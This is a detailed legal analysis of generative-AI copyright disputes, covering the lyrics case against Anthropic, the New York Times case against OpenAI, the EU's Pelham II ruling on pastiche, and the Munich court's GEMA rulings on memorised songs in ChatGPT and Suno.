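That user did not choose to copy anything. Someone who asks for the words of "American Pie" by name looks more like the television viewer, but the comparison is imperfect because the cable company was licensed to transmit the programme the viewer picked, while Anthropic had no licence for the lyrics. The judges in 2008 also distinguished a machine that obeys a command from a copy shop, whose employees make the copies a customer orders and whose owner can be liable for them. No employee makes a chatbot's copies,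 but the chatbot does more than obey a command, because it selects every word of the answer. I think the publishers have much the better argument on unrequested lyrics, but the question is open for lyrics requested by title.

Guardrails, the filters that stop Claude from reciting lyrics, matter to the arguments on both fair use and direct infringement. Alsup counted similar software in Anthropic's favour on fair use. The publishers now cite the filters as proof that Anthropic controls what Claude writes and therefore acts with the volition that direct infringement requires. Anthropic replies that it has long had guardrails and has strengthened them, while the publishers say it added them after the lawsuit. It would be perverse if a company could improve its defence against direct infringement by removing its filters, even though this would weaken its fair use defence.

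A plaintiff can usually avoid the question of who makes the copies by suing the company for its part in users' infringement. Lee allowed such claims against Anthropic in October 2025 (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion*), but Anthropic says the publishers dropped them the night before it filed its brief in April 2026. If so, and if Lee decides that users make the copies, the publishers will lose their claim over outputs however closely Claude followed their lyrics. In New York, Stein also refused at an early stage to dismiss claims that OpenAI was liable for its users' infringement (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025)), though he narrowed the news cases again in August 2026.

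Anthropic also objects that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs. This objection may not defeat liability, since the publishers cite decisions in which a copy supplied to an investigator counted as infringement. But it does weaken the outputs as evidence of lost sales, because an investigator would not have bought the lyrics elsewhere.

### Twenty-four passages in twenty million chats

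The New York news plaintiffs include The New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, and the technology publisher Ziff Davis. Their claims cover more than 10.8 million articles. On September 4, 2026, the plaintiffs, OpenAI and Microsoft all asked Stein for summary judgment. He had not ruled on fair use by late November, judging by the list of orders in OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*.

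OpenAI argues in its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) that ChatGPT almost never repeats the articles. Its expert searched 20 million conversations and found 24 verbatim passages, a rate of 0.00012 percent. The plaintiffs' experts found similar or lower rates, and the longest passages they identified were 29 and 43 words.

The percentage is not very informative. Most people who use ChatGPT are not asking about a newspaper article, so the rate across all conversations would be tiny even if the model recited articles freely on request. A separate test is better evidence for OpenAI. The company's expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then used more than 9,400 adversarial prompts to try to extract the text of 19 articles, and recovered 2.3 percent of it on average. The plaintiffs' experts used more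 than 250 million prompts, some on models the public cannot use. OpenAI reports that they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles they tested for, and on average under 4.4 percent of each. The Times alone claims about six million articles, so 2.6 percent could still be more than 150,000 articles.

The publishers respond that OpenAI should not be allowed to use the 20 million chats. In The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), they accuse OpenAI of failing to preserve other output logs and of misrepresenting its ability to search its data. A lawyer for the Daily News called this "hiding and destroying evidence", while OpenAI says it was protecting users' privacy (Free Speech Center's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). The accusation matters because a sample drawn from incomplete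 records may be unreliable. For the same reason, the publishers are pressing their output claims only against Microsoft until the court decides on sanctions.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). OpenAI now counts 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. That total equals the 20 million logs plus these 88 million. If it does include the older logs, the filter cannot be the main reason for the low rate, though nobody can count reproductions in logs that OpenAI failed to keep.

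### Does rare copying make the training unfair?

Repetition probably explains part of the contrast with Claude and the 499 songs. A model memorises text that appears often in its training data, and the words of a hit song appear on many websites, while most old news articles appear in few places.

A chatbot's answer can infringe copyright even if training the model was fair use. Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but sent the claims over its pirated library to trial. A judge could likewise hold a company liable for the lyrics its chatbot recited while excusing the copying used to train the model. Potential damages are much larger if the training was unfair, because they could extend to every protected work in the dataset rather than only those reproduced in answers.

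Outputs can still weigh against fair use for training, either because they show the training's purpose or because they replace the originals. Forty-three words do not replace a newspaper, and they may not even be enough for substantial similarity. OpenAI also points out that the plaintiffs' experts in the *Google Books* case extracted 16 percent of a book's text and the Second Circuit still found fair use. I think the news publishers' case on training is weak if it depends on verbatim answers, and the music publishers' case is considerably stronger because a model that supplies a song's full lyrics on request serves the same purpose as a lyric site.

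The news publishers also argue that OpenAI trained on news in order to deliver news, and that its own experts admit the models did not need news articles to generalise (PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026)). OpenAI replies that the publishers are confusing training with web browsing, and that browsing is what lets ChatGPT discuss current events (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)).

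### The government takes OpenAI's side

On September 1, 2026, the Department of Justice told Stein in a brief that training language models on written works is fair use. The brief is only advice, and it appears to be the first time the US government has taken a position in the lawsuits over AI training (Insurance Journal, *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case*, 2026).

The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) calls training "exceedingly transformative" because the model learns statistical patterns from texts that people wrote to inform or entertain. It relies heavily on *Google v. Oracle*, a precedent that *Warhol* seemed to narrow. Its remaining arguments are about policy, namely that licence fees would leave the field to the largest technology companies, subsidise established newspapers and help foreign competitors. The Copyright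 Office took nearly the opposite view of licences in its 2025 draft, and Judge Stein need not follow either opinion.

The government limits its argument to the training stage and accepts that collection, training and output may each raise separate questions. Sag notes that the government reaches its conclusion by separating training from any infringing outputs. A ruling that adopted this position would therefore not settle the claims over lyrics in Claude's answers or the web pages behind ChatGPT's answers.

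### Fetching today's news

ChatGPT's browsing feature, Browse, is a form of retrieval. It turns a user's question into a search query, sends the query to Microsoft's Bing and receives links with short snippets. ChatGPT then selects pages that look useful, requests their text and writes an answer with links. OpenAI argues that it takes only facts from the pages, and that in more than 96 percent of the instances the plaintiffs complain about, it received only Bing's snippets and never requested the article.

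Even if the answer contains only facts, OpenAI has copied any page it fetched, and that copy needs its own defence. OpenAI relies for this on the video game cases, as Ross did. It has a stronger argument than Ross that the copying was necessary, because software cannot extract facts from an article without reading it.

The difficulty is that people ask ChatGPT about the news for the same reason they read a newspaper, to find out what happened. In 2013 a New York judge rejected the fair use defense of Meltwater, a monitoring service that sent its customers excerpts of Associated Press stories. ChatGPT's answers use different wording from the articles they draw on, which may well keep them from infringing. But if their purpose is described as broadly as the Third Circuit described that of Ross's software, they serve the same purpose as the articles.

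The parties dispute the effect on the market. OpenAI's economist compared individual users' behaviour and found that taking up ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. The publishers cite a statement by the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that by June 2025 OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back. That ratio compares page collection with referrals and does not show how many readers publishers have lost. The publishers also cite more relevant evidence, Microsoft's own records showing that users click through less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches.

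As a fallback, OpenAI argues that publishers who did nothing to block its software gave it an implied licence. It announced in March 2023 that its browsing software would obey robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should not access on a website, and The Times took about a year to block it. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system, and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. An implied licence could excuse at most the copies OpenAI made before the publishers blocked it.

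The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has asked to file a brief supporting neither side. It agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Wikimedia has an interest in the outcome, since chatbots answer questions that would otherwise send readers to Wikipedia. But its position is narrower than the publishers', and Stein could adopt it without disagreeing with the government about training.

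## A two-second sample: Pelham II and pastiche in EU law

Fair use, the main issue in the American cases, has no equivalent in EU copyright law. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the 2001 copyright directive, held that member states may not add to the directive's closed list of exceptions and that judges may not go beyond it, even to protect free expression.

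Two provisions come closest to transformative use. One permits quotation for purposes such as criticism or review. The other, Article 5(3)(k), permits use for caricature, parody or pastiche, none of which the directive defines. Member states could originally choose whether to adopt either provision, but Lacourt (2026), in *CJEU*, notes that a 2019 directive made the exception for caricature, parody and pastiche compulsory. The 2019 rule applies to uploads to content-sharing services such as YouTube, and it covers quotation too.

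### Quotation and parody

Under the Court's 2019 ruling on sampling, the quotation exception applies only when the person quoting enters into a dialogue with the work, for example to illustrate an assertion or defend an opinion, and the audience can identify the quoted work. The exception suits a critic who plays eight bars to discuss them, but a producer who loops a drum pattern under a rap usually isn't commenting on the drums.

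The Court defined parody in *Deckmyn* (2014). Johan Deckmyn, a politician in the Flemish nationalist party Vlaams Belang, had handed out calendars in Ghent with a cover that imitated a 1961 comic book by Willy Vandersteen. In the original, a benefactor in a white tunic scatters coins to a crowd. The calendar put the mayor of Ghent in the tunic and replaced the people picking up the money with people in veils and people of colour. Vandersteen's heirs and others sued.

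The Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. A parody need not be original in its own right or make fun of the work it borrows from. Deckmyn's drawing mocked the mayor rather than the comic, so Souter in *Campbell* would have called it satire and wanted a separate justification for the borrowing. But the Court also told national judges to strike a fair balance between the two sides, and recognised that the heirs had a legitimate interest in not having the comic associated with a discriminatory message.

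Neither exception does much for an artist who borrows without joking or arguing about the source. For years, German artists in that position relied on a separate rule in German law.

### Two seconds of Kraftwerk

The German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of its rhythm and looped it under "Nur mir", a hip-hop track performed by Sabrina Setlur. Two founders of the band, Ralf Hütter and Florian Schneider-Esleben, objected, relying mainly on a record producer's right in a recording, which protects investment and does not depend on originality. Playing the same notes again does not infringe that right, and the founders argued that Pelham could have done that instead of copying the recording.

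The dispute began in 1999. Klassen-Rock (2026) reports in *Metall auf Metall* that it reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice five times, the Constitutional Court once and the Court of Justice twice. For much of that time the lawyers argued about section 24 of the German copyright statute, the "free use" rule, which let people publish an independent work created through the free use of someone else's. Judges considered whether the borrowed features had faded behind those of the new work. This rule was the nearest German law came to a general defence of transformative use. The Federal Court of Justice denied it to Pelham because he could have recorded the rhythm himself. In 2016 the Constitutional Court set that decision aside, finding that the judges had given too little weight to artistic freedom.

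The Court of Justice gave its first ruling, now known as *Pelham I*, on July 29, 2019. It held that record producers can prevent others from using even a very short sample of their recording, unless the sample has been modified so that it is unrecognisable to the ear. It also held that Germany could not keep its free use rule, section 24, because the directive's list contained no such exception. The German parliament repealed section 24 and enacted section 51a, an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, effective June 7, 2021.

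The appeal court in Hamburg then ruled separately on three periods, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour* (2026). Before December 22, 2002, the deadline for applying the directive, the sample was lawful under the older German law. After that date it infringed, so the defendants owed damages for releasing the song again in 2004 and had to surrender copies for destruction. From June 7, 2021, the same sample was lawful again, as a pastiche. Kraftwerk's side appealed the ruling on the last period, and the Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice what a pastiche is.

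### What infringes in the EU

A musician needs the pastiche exception only if the new work would otherwise infringe. The *Pelham I* test for recordings is whether a listener can recognise the sample. The Court of Justice of the European Union applied a similar test to copyright on December 4, 2025, in two joined furniture cases, one involving dining tables sold by the Swedish retailer Mio and the other involving konektra, which sells components for the USM Haller modular furniture system.

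In those cases the Court held that a national judge must decide whether the later maker has recognisably reproduced creative elements of the earlier work. It does not matter whether the two things make the same overall impression or how original the earlier one is. Judge Stein in New York reasoned differently when he let the authors' claim against OpenAI proceed partly because a summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of a novel.

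What the later maker adds also doesn't count under the test. Copying one recognisable creative element can be enough to infringe under *Mio* and *konektra*, however much original material surrounds it, whereas under the free use rule a strong new work could overshadow what it had borrowed. In EU law, artists who argue that a work is new because they added a great deal must therefore rely on an exception, which for most of them now means pastiche.

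### What makes a pastiche

The Court's Grand Chamber, the large panel that hears its most important cases, ruled in *Pelham II* on April 14, 2026. Dictionaries were little help in defining "pastiche", because people seldom use the word and some definitions include even imitations meant to deceive. The judges relied instead on the neighbouring words in the provision and on its purpose, which is to balance copyright against freedom of expression and of the arts. They also refused to read the exception strictly, because it gives users rights that protect those freedoms.

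In the English text of the ruling, reprinted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026), a pastiche evokes one or more existing works "while being noticeably different from them". It borrows some of their characteristic protected elements for "an artistic or creative dialogue" with them, and people must be able to recognise that dialogue.

A pastiche must openly evoke an existing work. The exception does not cover concealed imitation or plagiarism, because the judges thought that allowing either without permission would upset the balance with owners' rights. Combined with *Pelham I*, this means samplers may either distort a sample until nobody can recognise it, which infringes nothing, or use it openly and rely on pastiche. A half-hidden sample that an attentive fan can still pick out carries the most legal risk.

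Like a parody, a pastiche must be noticeably different from the work it uses, and the Court has never said how much difference is enough. The Hamburg judges had found "Nur mir" noticeably different from the sequence it used.

**Characteristic elements.** Dialogue with a work requires borrowing material that is typical of it. The pastiche exception must also cover protected expression, since people need no permission to use anything else. The copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati observes in IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026) that the ruling contains nothing specific about style. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advised the Court on the case, had warned that style is not always free to use, because someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may take elements that are original, especially in combination.

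The judges gave open imitation of style, tribute, and humorous or critical engagement as examples of dialogue. Humour is unnecessary, because requiring it would make pastiche the same as parody.

It is enough that a person who knows the earlier work, and has the understanding needed, can recognise the pastiche. Nobody has to prove what the artist intended. The judges chose this objective test for legal certainty. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* (2026) contrasts it with quotation, where the user must have a particular communicative purpose.

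The German judges had also asked whether pastiche was a catch-all for any artistic engagement with an earlier work. The Court said it was not, because the terms "parody" and "caricature" would be redundant if everything that evoked an earlier work and differed from it were a pastiche. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, had argued for a broader reading, in which pastiche need not involve any explicit interaction with the earlier work.

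### How much dialogue is enough?

Emiliou had proposed a narrower definition than the one the Court adopted. Under his definition, a pastiche adopts the distinctive "aesthetic language" of an earlier work and is intended to be recognised as an imitation. "Nur mir" would probably have failed that test, because the Hamburg judges had found that it was not an imitation of the rhythm's style or humorous. They did find artistic engagement. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), the song puts the rhythm into a different genre, but listeners can still recognise the allusion despite the slower tempo and shifted metre.

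On September 3, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice ruled for Pelham, accepting that the sample was lawful as pastiche. Deutschlandfunk's *BGH gibt im Sampling-Streit um Kraftwerk-Beat Produzent Moses Pelham teilweise Recht* (2026) describes this as a partial win. The years before June 2021 had gone badly for him. Schlinger's *OLG Frankfurt setzt sich in Urteil mit Pastiche-Schranke auseinander* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Frankfurt had considered the pastiche exception in another music dispute by late October.

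If a change of genre and a recognisable allusion amount to a dialogue, the requirement is easy to meet. It is hard to find any comment on "Metall auf Metall" in "Nur mir", and the definition does not take account of Kraftwerk's old complaint that Pelham could have played the rhythm himself. An American judge applying *Warhol* would have asked why he needed that recording. But too easy a test would bring back the catch-all that the Court rejected, since almost any sample in a new song evokes its source and differs from it. National courts will have to find a middle ground, and the ruling gives them little guidance on where it lies.

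Wolters Kluwer raises the related problem that if humorous engagement is one form of pastiche, every parody might also be a pastiche, making the parody exception redundant. *Deckmyn* suggests a difference, since a parody may use a comic book to mock a mayor, whereas a pastiche has to engage with the comic book itself. The parody exception therefore still covers jokes at the expense of third parties, although a court could narrow the difference by treating any amusing reuse as a dialogue with the original.

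The ruling may change less for working musicians than the headlines suggested, because distributors typically make artists promise that they have cleared their samples, and Wolters Kluwer expects this to continue. An artist with a plausible pastiche argument may get a cheaper licence. Continued licensing also protects obscure musicians, who might otherwise earn nothing when a hit samples their work.

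### Does a one-line prompt make a pastiche?

Many AI images do not need the pastiche exception because they copy no protected elements. In 2025 users of ChatGPT's new image tool made large numbers of pictures resembling the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation house. *From Sampling to Generative AI* (Migliore, 2026) notes that copyright does not protect the style, but that such pictures may also contain recognisable protected elements. A family photograph redrawn with soft colours and round eyes shares an overall impression with the films, which is not enough for infringement under *Mio* and *konektra*. If the user adds Totoro, the forest spirit from one of the films, the picture reproduces a creative element and needs a defence.

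The legal scholar Andres Guadamuz argues in *Pastiche or cliche* (TechnoLlama, 2026) that the new definition covers a substantial part of what generative AI produces. One of his examples is "Superman as painted by Caspar David Friedrich". Friedrich died in 1840, so only the use of Superman needs the exception. A comic-book hero in a Romantic landscape looks like a good candidate, because anyone who knows Superman will recognise the playful use of him, and the dialogue with the source is at least as strong as when a rap uses a Kraftwerk rhythm.

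"Superman flying over a city at night" is a harder case. The picture may differ from every existing panel and still be the kind of Superman picture that the copyright owner sells on posters. It could be called a tribute, but if every new drawing of a character counted as one, the exception would remove much of the owner's control over new versions. The same concern led the *Warhol* majority to reject new meaning as a sufficient test.

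The objective test for pastiche applies to what people can see in the finished picture. On this view, the length of the prompt does not decide whether a picture is a pastiche, and even a one-line prompt can produce one. The lack of an artist with a purpose is therefore less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Guadamuz adds that the user often does have a purpose, since someone who types "a llama by Banksy" is deliberately invoking Banksy.

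Others think the human's role still matters. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The pastiche exception in copyright law* predicts that the dialogue requirement will draw attention to the user's creative contribution, and that a defence will weaken the more an output looks like a substitute for its source. Parts of the judgment support this. The judges justified the exception by freedom of expression and artistic freedom, which software does not have. They also called a pastiche a "creation", and in the passage on sampling they referred to creating a new work, which in EU law normally means somebody's own intellectual creation.

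The wording is weak evidence, because the Court held in *Deckmyn* that a parody need not be original, and there is no obvious reason to demand more of a pastiche. The point about freedom is stronger. An objective test removes the need to prove intent, but a court could still ask whose expression it is protecting. That is easy to answer when a person asks for a joke about Superman and posts the result, but much less clear when a company automatically generates fifty thousand pictures to fill a stock library.

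Migliore raises the further problem that a user may not know the work the model draws on. Someone asks for a friendly forest monster and gets something close to Totoro. The Court's observer is an imaginary person who knows the work, so the user's ignorance should not defeat the exception. But it strains the word "dialogue", because the user would be paying tribute to a film she has never heard of. A court that wanted to refuse the exception could say that the picture merely repeats the character, and that a fan would see no comment or homage in it.

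Outputs that recite training data are easier to classify. Guadamuz writes that "memorisation is not dialogue", and Migliore agrees. At the other extreme, a generic fantasy landscape evokes no particular work, so it needs no exception and could not qualify as pastiche.

Music will test the limits of the pastiche exception sooner than pictures, because music generators are good at changing a song's genre. If a user has one turn a famous ballad into a polka, the result has a different genre and tempo but the ballad is still plainly recognisable, which is close to what the Hamburg judges found in "Nur mir". Yet a polka version of the whole song is a cover, and covers need a licence. The best ground for refusing the exception is that a pastiche uses "some" of a work's characteristic elements, while the polka takes the entire melody. The exception would be easier to justify for a generated track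 that borrows one distinctive riff.

### The limit the Court left out

The Grand Chamber quoted the three-step test but did not apply it. Guadamuz warns against concluding that the test no longer applies, since Article 5(5) of the directive still governs every exception on the list. Rosati thinks the judges built part of the test into the definition of pastiche by requiring an objective justification for the borrowing. Migliore thinks the test is likely to become the main restraint on AI outputs, because a generator can cheaply produce large numbers of pictures that compete with the works they borrow from. In a 2026 resolution, the European Parliament called for action against infringing AI outputs but asked that lawful exceptions, including pastiche, remain available.

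How much the three-step test limits the pastiche exception depends on whose use a judge examines. One person's picture of Superman hardly conflicts with the normal exploitation of the character, but a service that sells millions of such pictures might. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) reports that a Munich court held the music generator Suno, not its users, responsible for its output. If other courts take that view, the AI company would be the one claiming pastiche, for jokes and tributes its customers thought of.

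## Songs stored in a model: GEMA's cases against OpenAI and Suno

A company needs an exception such as pastiche only if it has copied something, and AI companies argue that a finished model contains no copies. The Munich Regional Court I has rejected that argument twice, in cases brought by GEMA, the German music society that manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers. GEMA won against OpenAI in November 2025 over song lyrics and against the music generator Suno in July 2026 over melodies.

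Whether a model contains the songs it was trained on matters because copyright is territorial. A songwriter has no claim under German law if a company copies her German song only while training a model in the United States, but she does if the finished model contains the song and the company stores that model on a server in Germany.

### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them verbatim in answer to simple questions.

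According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the judges distinguished three phases: turning works into training material, training the model, and using it. OpenAI's legal problem arose in the training phase. The judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and, according to PwC's *LG München*, ruled out a chance match because the lyrics were too long and complex. They concluded that the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, contained the lyrics.

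Under German law, a reproduction is a physical fixation of a work that lets people perceive it, directly or indirectly. According to the headnotes of LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), lyrics memorised in a language model meet this definition. It did not matter that the model held them as probabilities, because EU law covers reproduction "in any manner and in any form".

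OpenAI relied on the EU exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis. The judges held that a copy remaining in the finished model serves no further analysis. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they thought this was so clear that they did not need to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

The court also held OpenAI liable for the chatbot's output. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, reports the judges' view that simple prompts do not transfer liability to the user. The judges dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that attributing altered lyrics to the authors violated their personality rights.

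### Six songs and a music generator

Suno's users type in lyrics or a description, choose a style, and receive two recordings within seconds. Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings. It took the disputed songs from YouTube with stream-ripping software that bypassed the "rolling cipher", which hides each file's storage address to make downloading difficult.

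GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of six songs into Suno, with each song's title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. They ran the unchanged prompts 338 times in total and, for each song, submitted the output that showed the copying most clearly. At the hearing, the judges of the Munich Regional Court I (2026) played the originals and the outputs and compared the notation.

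| Song | Times GEMA entered the prompt | What the judges heard in the output |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Same key and tempo, nearly identical refrain melody |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | Verse melody almost note for note, simpler synthesizer riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | Same exchange between verse and choir, simpler bass riff |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | Verse melody nearly unchanged, beat twice as fast |
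| "Rasputin" | 8 | Same rhythm, refrain like a lower harmony to the original |
| "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of…)", refrain only | 4 | Same repeating melody over an alternating bass |

Applying the *Mio* test, the judges found creative elements of the originals recognisable in all six outputs. They then found four infringements:

1. **Training in the United States.** Suno copied the songs to prepare its training data and train versions 3.5 and 4 of its model.
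2. **Memorisation.** The models contained the songs, and Suno stored the models on servers in Germany.
3. **Offering the model.** By giving users in Germany access to models that contained the songs, Suno communicated the songs to the public, whether or not anyone requested them.
4. **Outputs.** Suno reproduced altered versions of the songs and communicated them to the public.

GEMA relied mainly on the right of making a work available to the public, which applies when people can reach the work at a time of their choosing. The judges found that offering the model did not infringe this right, because a user who may need 176 attempts to get a song cannot choose when it arrives. They did find that the offer infringed the broader right of communication to the public, because the songs were in the model and could be called up, and because a service with more than two million visitors in a month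 reaches a public even if it rarely produces copies. An appeal court that rejected memorisation would probably have to reject the infringement finding too, since it depends on the songs being in the model.

### How the judges found a song in a file of numbers

The judges inferred that Suno's model contained "Forever Young", though nobody had located the song inside it. Suno admitted training on the song, and the output resembled it closely and for too long to be a coincidence. The other possible explanation was that GEMA's prompts had supplied the music.

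Suno argued that the lyrics in the prompts had in effect determined the melodies, because lyrics fix the number of syllables, the stresses and much of the melodic contour. The judges replied that the same words can be set to any tune in any key, as a slow ballad or a fast dance song. They called the prompts simple and open-ended.

Lyrics do not contain a melody, but the prompts were more specific than "open-ended" suggests. Suno had trained its model on recordings paired with their titles, genres and lyrics, so someone who types in a song's title and full lyrics is giving the model the labels under which it learned that recording. Suno explained that rare labels lead to outputs with similar musical properties. Ordinary users are therefore less likely to come across a copy by accident. The role of labels also supports GEMA's case on memorisation, because a label can retrieve only what training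 has left in the model.

Suno also objected to how many attempts GEMA had made. At each step, part of Suno's system calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of sound, and the software then picks one, partly at random. Running the same prompt again changes the pick but not the probabilities, so the judges held that repetition had not steered the model towards the songs. It did give GEMA more chances to obtain a close match, but no realistic number of chances would produce the whole melodic plan of "Atemlos" by luck. The repetition matters more to the question of harm. GEMA said that other attempts had also produced infringing songs but did not submit them, so the judges could not tell how often copies came out.

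Finally, Suno said that its parameters were too small to hold even 1 percent of the training data. The judges answered that GEMA had claimed only six songs. A small fraction of 1 percent of several million recordings could still be thousands of songs, and hits that appear many times in the training data are the most likely to be among them.

### Is a model like an MP3?

A person can accept that a model can produce a song and still deny that it contains a copy. According to Pinsent Masons, some experts believe that a model stores information only in atomised form and assembles it in response to a prompt. Suno similarly argued that a copy must be a stable, identifiable object, and that no "parameter player" exists to play one from a model.

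The judges compared Suno's model to an MP3 file and a progressively stored JPEG. An MP3 leaves out sounds that people cannot hear, but the Court of Justice still treats storing a song as an MP3 as reproduction. Suno's training loses detail in a similar way, since it cuts recordings into slices of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and keeps only properties such as volume and timbre. A progressively stored JPEG scatters information about the image throughout its data, and a model can likewise store a song without any single parameter containing a recognisable piece of it. Suno said that no player existed, but the judges regarded its music generator as the player.

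Suno also cited a case in which the Court of Justice refused copyright protection for the taste of a spreadable cheese, because nobody can identify a taste precisely and objectively. The judges replied that this requirement determines what can be a protected work, not what counts as a copy of one, and that the dispute before them concerned music.

The comparisons answer the objections about lost detail and scattered storage but are weaker on retrieval. An MP3 player produces the same recording every time without the listener's help, while Suno's model produced a simplified version, on some attempts, for people who already knew the lyrics. This is a difference of degree, which researchers can measure.

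GEMA submitted several studies of memorisation as evidence. One of them, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), by A. Feder Cooper and colleagues, tested models whose parameters are public. The researchers split books into passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was above 50 percent. This is a demanding test, because the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6 percent across all 50 (0.986^50 is roughly 0.5).

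Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passed the test for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter novel, but for 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff against Meta. Whether Llama "contains its training data" therefore depends on the book, which supports the Munich judges' decision to look for six particular songs. Cooper and colleagues could calculate the probabilities directly because Meta had published Llama's parameters. GEMA had no access to Suno's parameters, so it had to argue from outputs.

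The study closest to Suno's case is *Bob's Confetti* (2025), by Roh and colleagues. They gave music generators nonsense lyrics that copied the sound, rhyme and rhythm of real ones, then measured how closely the results matched the originals in melody, rhythm and harmony, and had people listen to them. The Munich judges cited the finding that Suno's model was particularly likely to produce music closely resembling the original song. Suno says it now has filters that stop users from entering protected lyrics verbatim, but such filters would not necessarily catch words that only sound like those lyrics.

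### The English answer

One week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London decided in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not an infringing copy. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It relied instead on a rule against importing or dealing in infringing copies, including articles that would have infringed copyright if they had been made there. Getty argued that the model was such an article because Stability had copied photographs to make it, whether or not any photograph remained in it.

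Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, like a downloadable model. But she held that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that Stability's parameters had only ever recorded patterns and features learned from the pictures.

The English ruling differs from the Munich one partly because Getty had to win without proving storage. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* says that the UK ruling left key issues unresolved. The courts also disagree about what counts as a copy. The Munich judges accept that a model learns patterns, but they hold that patterns detailed enough to regenerate a song are a copy of it. Some of the English reasoning suggests that learned patterns can never be a copy, in which case a model would not be one however much text it recited. In December 2025 the English judge gave Getty permission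 to appeal on the question of infringing copies.

### How a Munich court came to apply fair use

GEMA also asked the judges to rule on Suno's copying in the United States. A German statute lets collecting societies such as GEMA sue wherever an infringement took place and, if the same infringer has acted in several places, bring all their claims in one of them. The legislature designed this rule in the 1960s, giving the example of a travelling event organiser who infringes copyright in one place after another.

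German courts often use their rules about which local court hears a case to decide whether Germany can hear it at all. Because Suno had infringed in Munich, the judges held that GEMA could add the American copying to the same lawsuit.

Suno objected that copyright is territorial. The judges answered that territoriality determines which country's law applies, and that EU rules required them to apply American law to acts in the United States. They declined to appoint an expert on American law. They read the statute and the American rulings the parties had supplied, and they could use the library of Munich's Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition. They established the facts under German rules of evidence, so their fair use analysis also relied on their finding that the model had memorised the songs.

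The German court imposed liability under American copyright law, although Bristows calls this the first European ruling that AI training conducted entirely outside the EU can create German copyright liability. The statute helps only collecting societies, so a songwriter suing alone could not use it.

### The four factors in Munich

On the **purpose and character** of the use, the judges accepted that training a music generator can in general be transformative. Following *Warhol*, they then looked at the particular use of these six songs. That use had led to recordings that people listen to for the same reason as the originals, and the service was commercial. Suno said it had meant to build software, not distribute songs, but the judges considered only the objective purpose. Suno also had not explained why it needed these recordings. The judges distinguished *Bartz* and *Kadrey* because users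 in those cases had received no substantial part of the books.

They also counted the stream-ripping heavily against Suno, comparing it to The Nation's use of a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs. They overstated their American support. Alsup had found training on the books fair and sent only the pirated library to trial, but they wrote that the books' pirated source had kept him from treating the training as transformative.

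The **nature of the work** favoured GEMA because songs are highly creative and the outputs showed that Suno had taken the creative parts. On the **amount taken**, Suno said it needed complete recordings because a model cannot learn from excerpts how a piece develops over several minutes. The judges replied that this is true of all music and does not explain why the technology needed these six songs. Alsup had accepted nearly the same argument from Anthropic. The Third Circuit's ruling in *Ross*, two months after the Munich judgment, gives some support to the stricter view.

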